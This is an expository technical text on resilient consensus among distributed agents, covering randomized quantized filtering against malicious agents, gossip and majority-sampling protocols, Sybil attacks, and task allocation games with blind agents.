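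Rounding can stop the agents from agreeing even if none of them is faulty. For example, five agents in a line might hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each receives only the value of the agent before it, and the first receives nothing. The third agent averages 2 and 3, gets 2.5, and rounds up to 3, the value it already had. The second, fourth and fifth agents also round back to their old values, so nothing ever changes. Always rounding down would let these agents agree, but a line that holds 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would then never change.

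Dibaji and colleagues let each agent round at random. An average *y* that is not a whole number becomes

$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} \lfloor y \rfloor & \text{with probability } \lceil y \rceil - y \\ \lceil y \rceil & \text{with probability } y - \lfloor y \rfloor \end{cases}$$

Here $\lfloor y \rfloor$ is *y* rounded down and $\lceil y \rceil$ is *y* rounded up. For example, 2.3 becomes 2 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, so rounding doesn't change the value on average. In the line of five, the second agent averages 1 and 2 and drops to 1 with probability 1/2 in each round. It then stays there, and the agents after it eventually follow.

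Agents need random rounding even with the filter. Dibaji and colleagues describe a network in which four normal agents hold 2, 2, 2 and 3, and a malicious fifth agent always reports 5. The network is (2, 2)-robust, and the filter discards the 5 every time, but if the normal agents round up, they never agree.

When all agents update at the same time and round randomly, the normal agents provably reach the same whole number with probability 1 if and only if the network is (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust. The filter requires the same condition for unrounded values.

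### Fixed update times divide six agents

The guarantee weakens if the agents update at different times and the attacker knows the timetable. Dibaji and colleagues show this with six agents, all linked to one another. Agents 1 and 2 are malicious, the other four are normal, and *f* = 2. Each normal agent starts with its own number as its value. Agents 3 and 4 update at even steps, and agents 5 and 6 update at odd steps. The malicious agents switch their values in time with these updates.

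| Step | Agents that update | Values of agents 1 and 2 | Values discarded | Values averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and the values of agents 5 and 6 | Those of agents 3 and 4 |
| Odd | 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 | 7, 8 and the values of agents 3 and 4 | Those of agents 5 and 6 |

Agents 3 and 4 soon agree on a value of 3 or 4, and agents 5 and 6 agree on a value of 5 or 6. The two pairs never agree with each other, because each discards the other pair's values along with the false ones. This network would be robust enough for all four normal agents to agree if they updated at the same time.

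Malicious agents 1 and 2 still show everyone the same value at any one time. But the two pairs act on the values they receive at different steps, so the malicious agents have the same effect as Byzantine agents that send low values to one pair and high values to the other.

For fixed update times, Dibaji and colleagues prove that a (2*f* + 1)-robust network is sufficient. With *f* = 2 and every agent linked to every other, this takes nine agents. Their claim that a smaller group can't be safe is too strict. Suppose two of seven agents are malicious. No matter how the five normal agents split into two camps, each agent in the smaller camp has at least three normal neighbours in the larger one. It can discard only two of their values, so it has to move towards the larger camp.

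The filter likewise needs seven agents in a fully linked group to withstand two Byzantine ones. In *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks*, Yuan and Ishii (2025) report that the network condition for Byzantine agents is the same with and without message delays. The network requirement is therefore higher for fixed update times than for simultaneous updates, but lower than (2*f* + 1)-robustness.

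### Random update times

Dibaji and colleagues replace the update schedule with random updates. At every step, each normal agent updates with a certain probability, independently of the other agents and of its own past. The probabilities can differ between agents, so nobody has to coordinate them.

In the group of six, the malicious agents must now choose their values without knowing which agents will update. Suppose agents 3 and 4 have agreed on the value 3, agents 5 and 6 have agreed on the value 5, and the malicious agents show the values 1 and 2. If agent 5 updates, it discards 1 and 2 as the two lowest values, keeps both 3s, and moves down to 4. With an update probability of 0.5, at least one of agents 5 and 6 updates on three steps out of four. If the malicious agents showed high values instead, the lower pair would move up in the same way.

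With random update times and no message delays, the normal agents agree with probability 1 if and only if the network is (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust. The same condition applies when all agents update together, but with random update times they don't need a common clock.

The proof adds the idea behind Ben-Or's protocol to the earlier argument for the filter. The highest and lowest normal values can only move towards each other, and because they are whole numbers, they settle after a limited number of changes. Suppose they settle at different values, with one group of agents at each extreme. As before, robustness ensures that a normal agent in one of the groups keeps at least one value from outside it. With some positive probability, this agent updates and rounds away from its group's value while no other normal agent joins either group. If this happens enough times in a row, one of the groups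 has no normal agents left, so the highest or lowest normal value must have changed after all. Such a run is possible from every state, and the agents get unlimited attempts.

### Seven agents in simulation

Dibaji and colleagues tested these results on seven agents with *f* = 1. The odd-numbered agents started at 1 and the even-numbered agents at 10. Agent 1 was malicious and switched between 1 and 10 at every step. The fixed timetable let agents 3, 5 and 7 update at even steps and agents 2, 4 and 6 at odd steps, so each group always received its own starting value from agent 1. The original network was (2, 2)-robust but not 3-robust, and adding five links made it 3-robust.

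| Network | Update times | Delays from agent 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2)-robust | All together | None | Agreement on 8 after 17 steps |
| (2, 2)-robust | Fixed | None | No movement |
| (2, 2)-robust | Random, probability 0.5 | None | Agreement on 7 after 28 steps |
| 3-robust | Fixed | None | Agreement on 4 after 20 steps |
| (2, 2)-robust | Fixed | 7 or 8 steps | No movement |
| (2, 2)-robust | Random | 7 or 8 steps | Groups stay at 1 and 10 |
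| 3-robust | Fixed | 7 or 8 steps | Agreement on 5 after 19 steps |
| 3-robust | Random, probability 0.4 | 7 or 8 steps | Agreement on 4 after 32 steps |

Without delays, a designer could defeat the attack either by adding five links or by making the update times random. The random version took 28 steps and the denser network took 20, although agents updated every second step on average in both cases. Dibaji and colleagues suggest that the random version may have been slower because its network was sparser. These are individual runs, so they illustrate the theorems but do not measure typical speed.

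Random timing cannot make up for a network that is not robust enough. When Dibaji and colleagues removed five links from the original network, it was no longer (2, 2)-robust, and the agents failed to agree even when they all updated together. Three stayed at 10, two stayed at 1, and the last kept moving between the two values. Without the malicious agent, the normal agents could still have reached consensus.

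### Message delays bring the deception back

This protection no longer holds in the rows with delays. Agent 1 still switches between 1 and 10, but its messages now take seven or eight steps to arrive. For agent 2, which holds 10, the delay is seven at even steps and eight at odd steps, so agent 2 always receives a value that agent 1 held at an odd step, which is 10. For agents 3, 5 and 7, which hold 1, the delays are reversed, so they always receive a value that agent 1 held at an even step, which is 1.

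The malicious agent broadcasts only one value at a time, but the delays cause different neighbours to receive different values at the same step. Agent 2 would receive 10 and the others would receive 1 at any step. Random timing cannot help, because the attack no longer depends on when the agents update.

Dibaji and colleagues prove that (2*f* + 1)-robust networks reach agreement despite delays, whether update times are fixed or random. They show that (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robustness is still necessary but no longer enough, as the simulation confirms. The condition Yuan and Ishii report for Byzantine agents lies between these two in strength. A designer who expects uneven delays should therefore choose a network that can withstand Byzantine agents, even if every message is a broadcast.

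Agents could also attach round numbers to their messages, as in Ben-Or's protocol, and combine only values from the same round. This would prevent a malicious agent from passing off an old value as its current one. But Dibaji and colleagues point out that all neighbours of a slow agent would have to wait for it before every update. Their agents instead use the latest value they have received, which suits vehicles and other machines that cannot stop to wait for a message.

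### No deadline

Dibaji and colleagues prove that agreement comes with probability 1, but they do not say how soon. At the doorway, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so a designer can calculate how long the robots are likely to wait. For the randomly timed filter, they prove only that the chance of success is above zero, so a designer cannot tell from the proof whether robots with an hour of battery left are likely to agree in time.

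Finding a time limit is difficult because the filter changes which links count. An agent may use a neighbour's value at one step and discard it at the next. Dibaji and colleagues left the problem for future research. The results available to them mostly covered agents that compute an exact average over two-way links, with no attackers.

Later papers prove limits for other rules:

- *Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints* (2022) describes a method with an exponential rate of convergence, which means that the remaining disagreement shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. It allows for Byzantine neighbours and for agents whose values must stay within individual limits.
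- Yemini and colleagues prove a rate for agents that receive trust signals about their neighbours. Once the agents have classified their neighbours correctly, the speed depends only on the links and weights among the normal agents. The chance that this rate applies approaches 1 exponentially as the observation period before averaging gets longer.

Yuan and Ishii cover whole-number values with random update times, which neither earlier result does, and extend the method to agents that relay values over several links. For example, a ring of eight agents can withstand one malicious agent if values travel up to four links, although the basic filter fails in any ring of more than three agents. They also report that longer relays speed up agreement. But their theorem for random update times again guarantees agreement with probability 1, with no deadline.

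### What the attacker must not predict

As in the earlier work on the filter, the malicious agents may know the other agents' values and coordinate their attacks. But Dibaji and colleagues assume that the attackers cannot predict when normal agents will update, as do Yuan and Ishii. Ben-Or's protocol relies on a similar assumption, that its opponent can know every past coin flip but no future one.

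In the group of six, an attacker who could predict the updates would regain part of its advantage. It could show low values when only agents 3 and 4 were about to update, and high values when only agents 5 and 6 were. It would still fail when members of both pairs updated at the same step, because it could not show low and high values at once. With an update probability of 0.5, this happens on 9 steps out of 16, so the agents would still converge, but probably more slowly.

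Secrecy matters much more if only one randomly chosen agent updates at each step, because an attacker who could predict the choice could keep the two pairs apart forever. A designer who uses such a scheme has to protect the source of the random numbers as carefully as a secret key. For instance, if all the robots run the same random-number program from a known starting value, an attacker can calculate the order of updates in advance.

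## Agreement through random meetings in large groups

With the random update times in the last section, each agent still depends on a fixed set of neighbours. In gossip, every agent picks new partners at random in each round. Very large groups can then spread news and agree on a choice with only a few messages per agent, provided the partners really are random.

### How news reaches everyone

*Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations* (2025) describes the basic model, in which an agent picks a member of the group uniformly at random and either pushes a message to that member or pulls one from it.

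Suppose one of 1,000 warehouse robots finds an exit blocked, and every robot that has the news pushes it to a random robot in each round. At first, the number of informed robots almost doubles each time. Later, most messages go to robots that already have the news. The last few robots take longest, because in any round each has about a 37% chance that nobody picks it. Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989), in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, a paper first presented in 1987, give the expected number of rounds for *n* agents as

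$$\log_2 n + \ln n + \text{a constant}$$

The first term covers the doubling, and the second covers the wait for the last agents. Without the constant, 1,000 agents need about 17 rounds and a million need about 34.

Pulling reaches the last agents much faster than pushing. If 10% of the agents lack the news and each asks a random partner, only a tenth of them ask someone who also lacks it. The share without the news falls to 1% after one round and 0.01% after two. With pushing, it would fall to about 4% and then to 1.6%.

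Demers and colleagues developed these methods for a directory of names and addresses that Xerox kept on several hundred servers. Originally, a server mailed each new entry to all the others, but some messages got lost and some servers were missing from the sender's list. As a backup, each server regularly compared its whole database with that of a random partner. This is reliable but slow, so they added a method that uses fewer resources, in which a server sends a new entry to one partner after another until it has contacted *k* that already had it. In simulations with 1,000 servers, the share that never received the entry fell from 18% with *k* = 1 to 0.12% with *k* = 5, while the number of messages per server rose from 1.7 to 6.7. Occasional comparisons of whole databases reach the remaining servers with probability 1.

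### Lost messages and crashed agents

No link or agent is indispensable to this process, because an agent that fails to reach one partner will pick another in the next round. Lost messages only slow it down. If each message has a chance ℓ of getting lost, the number of informed agents at first grows by a factor of 2 − ℓ per round instead of 2, and the last agents wait longer in proportion. The expected time becomes roughly

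$$\log_{2-\ell} n + \frac{\ln n}{1-\ell}$$

For 1,000 agents, losing 10% of messages raises the time from about 17 rounds to 18, and losing 50% raises it to 31. Crashed agents have a similar effect, since messages sent to them are also wasted.

Pulling loses more of its advantage when connections fail. Demers and colleagues point out that once nearly everyone has the news, an agent still lacks it after *m* attempts only if all *m* connections failed. The probability of this is about ℓ to the power *m*, where ℓ is the connection failure rate. With a failure rate of 10%, each round therefore leaves about a tenth of the remaining agents without the news, whereas with perfect connections each round would square the share of all agents who lack it.

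### Averaging in pairs

Agents can also calculate an average through random meetings. *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) analyses a scheme in which each agent wakes at random times and averages its value with that of one neighbour. This averaging doesn't change the sum of the values, so if all agents are normal, they converge to the exact average of their starting values.

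The speed depends on the network and on how often each pair meets. Boyd and colleagues collect the expected effect of one meeting in a matrix and show that its second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, determines the speed. If *D*(*t*) is the sum of the squared distances from the average after *t* meetings, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D(t)] \le \lambda_2^{\,t}\, D(0)$$

If all ten robots in the aisle could contact one another, λ₂ would be 8/9, so each meeting would remove a ninth of the expected total. That total starts at 2,062.5 square metres and would fall below one square metre after 65 meetings. If the robots can contact only those within 10 metres, λ₂ is closer to 1 and they need more meetings. Boyd and colleagues also show how agents can speed up averaging by adjusting their contact probabilities, using only local communication. For wireless sensors scattered at random, however, the simplest way of choosing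 partners is within a constant factor of the fastest.

Losing one of the two messages in an exchange does more harm here than it does when agents spread news. Suppose robots 5 and 7 are at 25 and 35 metres when they meet. Robot 7 receives the 25 and moves to 30, but its reply gets lost, so robot 5 stays at 25. The group's total falls by 5 metres, and its average drops from 27.5 to 27 metres. Later meetings cannot correct this, because they preserve the new total.

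Random partners do not protect the average from a stubborn agent any better than fixed neighbours do.

### A vote among three

A group that has to choose between two options can use a majority vote instead. In each round, every agent asks three random agents for their current choice and adopts the one that at least two of them give. If a share *p* of a large group holds the correct choice, the chance that all three answers are correct is *p*³, and the chance that exactly two are is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The share in the next round is therefore

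$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If 60% of the agents start with the right choice, that share rises to 64.8%, 71.6%, 80.3%, 89.9% and 97.2% over five rounds. After two more rounds, only about 2 agents in 100,000 still hold the wrong choice. No agent counts the whole vote or learns that 60% were right at the start. The gain comes from the group's repeated sampling, which makes this a simple case of emergent robustness.

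This effect requires more than one answer. If each agent copies a single random partner, agents are as likely to pick up an error as to lose one, so *p* stays the same on average. *An Analysis of Avalanche Consensus* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Schneider, 2024) derives the progress per round for any sample size. It finds that two answers give the same expected share in the next round as three, with a third fewer messages, if an agent switches only when both answers disagree with its own choice.

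The rule amplifies whichever choice is ahead, and agreement takes longer when the vote is closer. Near an even split, the leading side's margin above 50% grows by about half each round. At an exact tie, the expected change is zero, and the group has to wait for chance to give one side a small lead.

### Agents that always vote wrongly

Now let a fraction *b* of the whole group always give the wrong answer, and let *p* be the share of normal agents with the correct choice. A random answer is then correct with probability *s* = (1 − *b*)*p*, and the next share among the normal agents is

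$$p' = 3s^2 - 2s^3$$

The correct share stops changing when $p'$ equals *p*, which happens at

$$s = \frac{3 \pm \sqrt{9 - 8/(1-b)}}{4}$$

Dividing the two solutions by 1 − *b* gives the starting share that the normal agents must exceed and the share at which they then settle.

| Agents that always vote wrongly | Correct share needed at the start | Correct share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 50% | 100% |
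| 1% | above 51.5% | 99.97% |
| 5% | above 58.9% | 99.0% |
| 10% | above 74.1% | 92.6% |
| more than 11.1% | no start is enough | 0% or close to it |

With *b* = 10%, a correct majority does not last if 70% of normal agents vote correctly at the start, even though they make up 63% of all agents. The correct share of normal agents falls slowly at first, to 69.1% and then 67.9%, drops below half in the eighth round, and is under 1% by the thirteenth. If *b* exceeds 1/9, the number under the square root is negative, so no correct majority can last. Larger samples raise this limit, to about 16.5% when agents take the majority of five answers.

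These figures illustrate how the rule behaves in a very large group, where chance variations cancel out, and do not guarantee the same result in a group of fifty. They also assume that the faulty agents always vote the same way, whereas an attacker trying to prevent agreement would support whichever side is behind.

### Why the proved limits are lower

A published threshold for a clear starting lead comes from *Rapid Asynchronous Plurality Consensus* (2016), which analyses the version with two answers. Its attacker may change the choices of any *F* agents after every round, where

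$$F = \frac{c_1(c_1 - c_2)}{8n}$$

and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the numbers of agents that support the leading choice and the runner-up. With 10,000 agents split 6,000 to 4,000, the attacker may change 150 agents per round, or 1.5%. In the large-group calculation, an attacker would have to change 4.8% to cancel the gain from 60% to 64.8%. With a split of 8,000 to 2,000, the figures are 6% and 9.6%. The theorem is more cautious partly because it has to leave room for bad luck in the sampling.

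The limits are far lower when the group may start from any state, including a tie. Doerr, Goldberg and colleagues (2011), in *Stabilizing consensus with the power of two choices*, study the median rule, in which an agent takes the middle value among its own and those of two random agents. With only two possible values, this gives the same formula, 3*p*² − 2*p*³. They prove that an attacker may corrupt up to √*n* agents at any time and the group will still, with high probability, almost agree within time of order

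$$\log m \,\log\log n + \log n$$

where *m* is the number of possible values. Doerr, Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in an earlier version with the same title, define almost agreeing as a state in which all but a number of agents proportional to the attacker's limit hold one value and keep it. The agents do not find out when they have reached this state.

For 10,000 agents, √*n* is 100, or 1% of the group. For a million, it is 1,000, or 0.1%, so the proved tolerance is a smaller share of a larger group. The share shrinks because an attacker can keep a tie from breaking. If a million agents are evenly split, a round of random sampling typically gives one side a lead of a few hundred agents. An attacker who can change somewhat more agents than that can cancel the lead every round, before it grows.

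Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat, in *A Simple Population Protocol for Fast Robust Approximate Majority* (2008), use even simpler agents, which meet in random pairs. Each agent holds *x*, *y* or a blank. At each meeting, one agent influences the other, which becomes blank if it holds the opposite choice and adopts the first agent's choice if it is already blank. An agent therefore has to meet two supporters of the other side before it switches. With high probability, a group of *n* agents agrees within order *n* log *n* meetings, so the meetings per agent grow only logarithmically. The larger side wins if its lead is big enough. According to *Byzantine-Resilient Population Protocols* (2021), the lead must grow faster than √*n* log *n*, and the number of Byzantine agents must grow more slowly than √*n*. These are growth rates, so a designer with 500 robots cannot use them to work out exactly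 how many may be faulty.

The median rule has a further weakness when there are more than two values. Suppose half the robots vote for door 1 and half for door 3, and an attacker switches a few votes to door 2, which is blocked. The middle value of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so while doors 1 and 3 have equal support, the share for door 2 grows by about half in each round. *Stabilizing Consensus with Many Opinions* (2015) describes an attack of this kind that alters only log *n* agents and can make the group settle on a value that no normal agent proposed. A value in between may be harmless when robots are choosing a meeting point on an open floor, but a majority rule is safer for choosing between doors because it does not favour middle values.

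An agent that pulls values has to send a request and wait for the reply, and an attacker who sees the requests can work out what values will come back. *Breaking the $\tilde\Omega(\sqrt{n})$ Barrier* (2018) reports that even an attacker with slightly outdated information can defeat the median rule this way with a number of faults of order √(*n* log *n*). In the paper's protocol, agents therefore push their values to random partners, which takes a single step and gives the attacker no time to react.

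Blocked agents are easier to handle because other agents can tell when an answer is missing. In *A Lightweight Approach for State Machine Replication* (2025), each server asks six random others for their values. It adopts the median if at least three reply, and otherwise becomes undecided until a later round. If half the servers are blocked at random, each working server still gets enough replies about 66% of the time.

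### From a vote to a decision

An agent's latest vote is a poor basis for action because votes keep changing even after the group has settled. With 10% of agents voting wrongly, 7.4% of the normal agents still hold the wrong choice at any moment. Which agents are wrong changes from round to round, so a robot that acted on its latest vote would be wrong about one time in 13.

Team Rocket, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Probabilistic Leaderless BFT Consensus through Metastability*, address this in a family of protocols named Snow, which they use for a payment system, Avalanche. In the version called Snowflake, each agent repeats these steps:

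1. It asks *k* random agents for their current choice.
2. If at least α of them agree, it adopts their choice. The designer sets α above half of *k*.
3. It counts how many samples in a row have supported the same choice, and starts again if the choice changes or a sample falls short of α.
4. When the count reaches β, it decides and stops.

Snowball, a later version, also keeps a running total for each choice and switches only when the other choice has the higher total. Team Rocket and colleagues measured about 3,400 transactions per second and a confirmation time of 1.35 seconds for Avalanche in a large deployment, but these measurements do not test resistance to attack.

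The safety guarantee is that two normal agents decide differently with a probability of at most ε, which the designer can make very small. If there are more attackers than the designer planned for, this probability rises gradually, whereas a guarantee that assumes at most *f* attackers no longer holds with *f* + 1. The progress guarantee is weaker. Agents are highly likely to decide within on the order of log *n* rounds only if the number of attackers is at most on the order of √*n*. With more attackers, Team Rocket and colleagues guarantee only a positive probability of finishing within a set time.

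The assumed attacker can see every agent's state and coordinate all faulty agents instantly, but cannot delay or change messages between normal agents. Ben-Or's protocol allows the attacker to delay messages, but requires agents to exchange messages with the whole group.

Amores-Sesar and colleagues later found a conflict between safety and speed in the stopping rule. Requiring a longer run of matching samples makes a wrong decision less likely, but a few attackers can keep breaking the run. Team Rocket and colleagues plot a configuration with *k* = 10, α = 8 and β = 150. Suppose all normal agents already agree and 10% of the group always gives the other answer. A sample then succeeds about 93% of the time, and an agent needs about 780,000 rounds on average to get 150 successes in a row. Lowering α to 7 reduces this to about 460 rounds, but makes it easier for attackers to sway a sample.

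Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that choosing a better β cannot fix this. If the chance of failure becomes negligible as β increases, the waiting time must grow faster than any polynomial in β. They propose a different stopping rule that makes the chance of failure negligible and takes on the order of β + log *n* rounds. They also find that Snowball's longer memory does not reduce the expected number of rounds, and that samples larger than about 20 add many messages but little speed. Their analysis assumes fixed rounds and a group in which everyone can contact everyone.

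Avalanche had a separate problem. To save traffic, it reused messages between votes on different transactions, which made the votes depend on one another and allowed a single malicious participant to delay a transaction. Later versions fixed this flaw, according to Amores-Sesar and colleagues, and Avalanche has since moved from a branching structure to a single chain of decisions. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) describes Snowman, the single-chain version of the protocol, which still relies on repeated random samples and confidence counters.

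### False identities and biased samples

Every limit on the share of faulty agents assumes that one attacker counts as one agent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that this assumption can fail in open computer networks, where one machine can appear under many names. With samples of three, the limit is 1/9, so an attacker facing 900 normal agents needs only 113 false identities to exceed it. A single computer may be able to create that many in seconds. Douceur concludes that without a logically centralised authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

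One solution is a trusted agency that certifies each identity. It is needed only when an agent joins, so the group can still run without a coordinator afterwards, but anyone who takes over the agency can admit any number of false agents. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers and finds that about half either recommend certification or describe the problem without solving it. Team Rocket and colleagues leave protection against false identities to a separate mechanism and favour proof of stake, which ties voting power to money that a participant has committed. This makes a large share of the vote expensive, although it does not prevent false identities. Robots can also detect false identities with the radio-direction test from Yemini and colleagues' scheme.

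Even when every agent's identity is genuine, an attacker can gain influence by getting its agents sampled more often. Suppose 5% of agents are malicious and have filled the other agents' contact lists with their own addresses, making them three times as likely as others to be chosen. They then supply 13.6% of all answers, above the limit of 1/9 (11.1%). Team Rocket and colleagues assume that each newcomer can connect to enough normal agents to get an unbiased view of the network, but an attacker who controls a newcomer's first contacts could prevent this.

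Distance can bias the sample even without an attacker. A robot with a short-range radio can ask only nearby robots, so ten faulty robots in one bay may dominate every sample taken there, even in a fleet of a thousand. Demers and colleagues made Xerox's servers favour nearby partners because this reduced traffic on long-distance lines and spread updates almost as fast. That trade-off is sensible for honest servers copying a directory, but in a vote it would give a local cluster of faulty agents more influence.

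### Errors that many agents share

Sampling corrects individual errors only if most agents start out right. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 60% chance of identifying the safe exit. If their errors are independent, about 600 start with the correct choice, a wrong majority is extremely unlikely, and voting spreads the correct choice to nearly everyone. But if the errors have a common cause, such as smoke that misleads every camera at once, all 1,000 robots are wrong together 40% of the time. Voting then no longer helps, even though each robot is as reliable as before. Agents that run copies of one language model can share errors in the same way.

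A shared fault can also take a group past its limit all at once. If 30% of the robots run the same software version and an update makes them all vote wrongly, *b* jumps from 0 to 30%. A designer can reduce this risk by varying the sensors and software across the group, and random sampling is not a substitute for doing so.

At Xerox, the fault was in the rule that every server followed. Servers compared their directory entries each night, and when two servers found a difference, they mailed the correct entry to all servers. This worked while disagreements were rare. But if an update had reached only about half of the servers, many of them found a difference on the same night, and each mailed every server. For a directory section stored on 300 servers, this could produce 90,000 messages a night, which overloaded the network and disrupted mail, file transfer and other services, even though no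 server had crashed or been attacked. Demers and colleagues removed the mailing step.

### False and outdated news

Gossip spreads a false report as fast as a true one. If one of 1,000 robots pushes a false report that an exit is open, over half of the group will typically have it after ten rounds. A correction sent afterwards cannot overtake it, as with false values in averaging. A digital signature can prove which robot sent a report, but not that the report is true.

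When entries conflicted, Xerox's servers kept the one with the newest timestamp. This works when the servers are honest and their clocks are accurate. But a malicious server could give a false entry a future date, and every normal server would then replace the correct entry with it.

Removing information is harder than spreading it. If one server deletes an entry, its next random partner may still have a copy and send it back. Demers and colleagues therefore replace a deleted entry with a "death certificate", a dated notice that spreads like any other update and cancels older copies. The servers cannot keep every certificate forever, but if they discard them after 30 days, a server that has been offline for longer can bring a deleted entry back.

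To prevent this, a few randomly chosen servers keep each certificate for much longer and send it out again if the old entry reappears. For the Xerox network, this would have extended the protection from 30 days to several years. But as the network grows, a certificate takes longer to reach every server. If that time exceeds the period for which all servers keep certificates, old entries reappear more often, and the certificates sent out to cancel them slow the network further. Demers and colleagues warn that this ends in "catastrophic failure" unless all servers keep certificates for longer as the network grows.

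## Random task choice when agents cannot hear each other

Voting and gossip lead agents to make the same choice, but some work requires them to make different ones. Drones searching a disaster area, for example, cover more ground if each takes a different street. A central coordinator could assign the streets. Without one, the drones have to observe which streets the others have taken, and rough terrain, damaged infrastructure or jamming can prevent this.

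Suppose two robots can each take one of two tasks, worth 10 and 9, and a second robot on the same task adds nothing. If the robots can observe each other, they split up and earn 19. If they can't, and each takes the better task, they earn only 10. But if each flips a fair coin, they split up half the time, and their expected total is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 19 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 9 = 14.25$$

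This is 75% of the maximum. A coin with a slight bias towards the better task would add only about 0.01.

With *n* agents and *n* equally valuable tasks, identical choices earn 1/*n* of the maximum. If every agent picks at random, the chance that nobody picks a particular task is (1 − 1/*n*) to the power *n*, so the expected share is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

This is 65% for ten agents and approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, in large groups.

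A fixed plan, in which robot 1 always takes task 1 and so on, would achieve the full value without any messages. But the designer would have to know the tasks in advance, and if a robot crashed, no other robot would do its task.

### The price of anarchy

Researchers often model this problem as a game. The designer gives each agent a utility function, a score that the agent tries to maximise. A common choice is the agent's marginal contribution, which is the group's total value with the agent minus the total without it. A robot that joins an occupied task therefore scores zero. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can raise its own score by changing only its own choice. The price of anarchy measures how bad such an equilibrium can be:

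$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{total value at the worst Nash equilibrium}}{\text{highest possible total value}}$$

A higher price of anarchy is better, despite the name. According to *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou began this line of research in 1999. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, cautions that a bound on the price of anarchy is meaningful only if the agents reach an equilibrium.

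*The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization* (Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect of lost observation with five agents. Agents 1 to 5 each have their own task, worth 1, 3, 2, 4 and 6 respectively, and any of them can instead take a shared task worth 5. The best total is 20, reached when agent 1 takes the shared task and the others take their own. The table gives the worst equilibrium in four situations.

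| State of agents 3, 4 and 5 | Agents on the shared task | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 17 |
| Blind: they cannot observe the others | 3 and 4 | 15 |
| Isolated: blind, and the others cannot observe them | 2, 3 and 4 | 12 |
| Disabled: they do no work | 2 | 6 |

A blind agent in this model acts as if it were alone. The shared task is worth 5, more than agent 3's or agent 4's own task, so both agents take it.

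If all agents observe one another and extra agents bring diminishing returns, the price of anarchy is 1/2. Grimsman and colleagues prove that with *k* blind agents and marginal-contribution scores, the price of anarchy is 1/(1 + *k*), so a single blind agent does not lower the guarantee. If all *n* agents are blind, it falls to 1/*n*. It cannot fall further, because the best possible total comes from at most *n* tasks, none worth more than the best task that a blind agent has chosen. Disabled agents remove any guarantee above zero, since a missing agent may have been the only one able to do the most valuable task.

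Partial observation gives results between those of full observation and none. *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that choose one after another. Performance falls roughly in proportion to the size of the largest group whose members decide independently of each other. If the number of links is limited, the best design divides the agents into equal teams and lets each agent learn all earlier choices in its team.

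Changing the utility function does not solve the problem. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, report that a better function can raise the guarantee from 1/2 to 1 − 1/*e* in problems of this kind when agents have full observation. In their numerical results for networks with blind agents, however, no function had a better guarantee than marginal contribution.

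### How often the worst case occurs

These guarantees describe the worst possible problem. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, generated 18,000 random problems with two to six agents and up to nine tasks. The agents took turns switching to their best available task. With full observation, they earned about 98% of the maximum on average and always more than half. Wesley and Brown then removed observation links one by one, which produced over 270,000 problems. The worst result was half the maximum or less in only 3.9% of them. Many of these problems had most of their links intact, so 3.9% is not the failure rate of a fully blind group.

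Agents that observe only some of the others can also fail to settle on tasks. In one of Wesley and Brown's examples, three agents share two tasks, worth 1 and 0.01. Agent A observes only C, B observes only A, and C observes only B. Each agent switches tasks if it is on the same task as the agent it observes. With only two tasks, at least one agent is always in that position, so the switching never ends. Such cycles occurred in about 6% of the problems that had equilibria of different values under full observation.

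Random choice can also help blind agents leave very bad equilibria, because they lose little by switching tasks. Seaton and Brown's *All Stable Equilibria Have Improved Performance Guarantees in Submodular Maximization* gives an example with one normal agent and three blind ones. The normal agent can do only a central task worth 1. Each blind agent can do the central task or a private one worth 0.95. All three blind agents choose the central task, so the group earns 1 out of a possible 3.85, or 26%. By its own score, each blind agent would lose only 0.05 by switching to its private task, so a little randomness often makes it switch. If the private tasks were worth only 0.3, the blind agents would prefer the central task much more strongly, but the group would still earn 1 out of a possible 1.9, or 53%.

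Seaton and Brown prove that this pattern is general. For marginal-contribution scores, the price of anarchy is at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{2},\ \frac{1}{1+k-S}\right\}$$

where *S* is the total score the blind agents would give up by switching to their best choices for the group, divided by the group's total at the worst equilibrium. A very low total is possible only if *S* is small. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) reports a similar fragility in games where agents compete for roads or network links.

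### Log-linear learning

An agent can favour good tasks and still choose at random. In log-linear learning, one randomly selected agent at a time reconsiders its task while the others keep theirs. It chooses task *a* with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{U(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{U(a')/\tau}}$$

where *U*(*a*) is the agent's score for the task and the sum covers all tasks open to it. The temperature, τ, sets the amount of randomness. Near zero, the agent almost always takes the task with the highest score. At very high temperatures, it chooses almost uniformly.

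The formula gives the following long-run averages for the two robots with tasks worth 10 and 9.

| Temperature | Share of maximum with observation | Share of maximum when blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 52.6% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 70.9% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 74.1% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 75.1% |

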